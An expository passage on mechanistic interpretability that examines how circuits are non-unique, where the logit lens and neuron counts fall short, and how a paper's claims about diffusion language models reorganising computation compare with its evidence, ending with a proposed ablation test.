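A trained network can contain many circuits that perform the same task, and each circuit can have many interpretations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 of them did the task perfectly. On average, each of these had 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. They also found many alternatives when they started from the algorithm. They tried two ways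 of building exclusive-or from simpler gates and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted perfectly.

Widening a toy network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks together, so they may allow fewer alternative interpretations than a toy network does, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

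*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" when two circuits with little overlap both reproduce a model's behaviour across a task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that Chen and colleagues found such circuits, with different structures, in large language models. In one very sparse circuit, no single connection was necessary. The maps of Qwen and Dream on Countdown could show two such circuits, if both models contain both routes and differ only in which one scores higher. The ablation in layers 2 to 8 makes this less likely for Dream, the diffusion model, but its parent, Qwen, has not been tested.

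### Reading a role from a component's output

The logit lens is least reliable for components that feed into other components instead of directly into the output. It is therefore more reliable for Qwen than for Dream on the names task, because far more of Qwen's leading connections run straight to the output. Some of Dream's apparent loss of specialisation could come from components that send a precise signal to a later layer, because the logit lens can show such a signal as a vague preference among words.

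Kong and colleagues treat the readings as a diagnostic, not as predictions the model makes at that point. They use the output matrix as a shared frame of reference for the parent and converted models. This is reasonable for late components, which feed into the output, but less informative about layers 0 to 6, where DiffuLLaMA has most of its leading connections on Countdown.

Their neuron analysis has a related problem, because it studies single coordinates of the residual stream. A feature with the vector (5, 0) lies entirely in one coordinate. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes its vector to about (3.5, 3.5), split equally between two coordinates. If every weight matrix were rotated to match, and the scaling in the normalisation steps were absorbed into the weights, the model would give exactly the same outputs, but a count of specialised neurons would make the feature look distributed.

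The converted model starts from the parent's coordinates, so a complete rotation is unlikely. A partial rotation could still flatten the counts without changing how many features the model has or how cleanly it separates them. Comparing directions found separately in each model, for example with sparse autoencoders, would be a better test than comparing coordinates.

### How the wording changed

According to the January 2026 abstract, diffusion training "fundamentally reorganizes internal computation". A later abstract omits "fundamentally" and reads "reorganizes internal computation to support non-sequential global planning". The later wording fits the evidence better, because an unqualified claim of fundamental change would also apply to the names task, where the computation stays at roughly the same depth.

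However, the phrase "to support" in the new wording is itself a claim about what the reorganisation is for. The ablation on Countdown shows that the model needs certain early components, but not that those components plan. They could equally encode the numbers in a form that later layers use for planning, in which case removing them would do the same damage. The same version also describes the ablation as "unambiguous causal evidence" that the early layers carry out the core algorithm, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

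The paper also describes its method inconsistently. One passage describes a search for the minimal subgraph responsible for a task, but the study just keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring connections. The method section states that pairing each model with its parent isolates the effect of the objective, but the paper's list of limitations contradicts this.

### What makes a circuit claim stronger

Some of the instability comes from methods that researchers can improve. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for image classifiers that guarantees a circuit will survive limited changes to the data used to find it. Across 100 image classes, circuits from runs with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.973, and every class was above 0.95. A stable method can still return the same one of several possible circuits every time, but it rules out chance as an explanation for a difference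 between two models. Before using this procedure to compare language models, researchers would first have to show that it works as well on them.

A circuit can get an extreme faithfulness score even when its error is small. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's, so the ratio can become very large when the model's own effect is small. If the model shifts a probability by 0.80 and the circuit shifts it by 0.74, faithfulness is 0.93. If the shifts are 0.02 and 0.08, faithfulness is 4, although the circuit is off by the same 0.06. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* attributes many extreme scores on individual prompts to this small denominator and considers them largely benign.

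After presenting their 85 circuits, Méloux and colleagues discuss a more basic defence, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control what the model does. An engineer who wants to edit a fact can use any explanation that shows where an edit will work. But this defence doesn't support claims about how training changed a mechanism. If each model has several valid explanations, two researchers could compare different pairs of explanations and reach opposite conclusions about whether anything changed.

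A claim about mechanism needs evidence from methods that fail in different ways. The copying circuit that Catruna and Radoi found in small diffusion models is a good example, because weight analysis shows what the heads can do and ablation shows that the model relies on them.

Predicting new behaviour provides evidence that none of these tests provides. The names circuit in GPT-2 small implied that the model would make more mistakes if both names appeared twice, and it did. If the circuit merely fitted the original prompts, we would have no particular reason to expect this prediction to be right. The result rules out alternative circuits that imply a different outcome, but it can't prove that the circuit is unique.

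The evidence for reorganisation includes a replication in a second pair of models and an ablation with controls. It still lacks an analysis of what the relevant components compute and a falsifiable prediction.

One way to test the early-planning account on the example "□ × (8 − 4)" is to block attention in Dream's first few layers from the place where Dream predicts the blank to the tokens on its right. If those layers combine the target with the visible end of the equation, the block should make Dream much worse at choosing 6. It should matter far less when the rest of the equation is also blank, because those tokens then carry little information. If Dream still chose 6 despite the block, later layers would have to be gathering the information instead, and the early-planning account would be wrong about this step.
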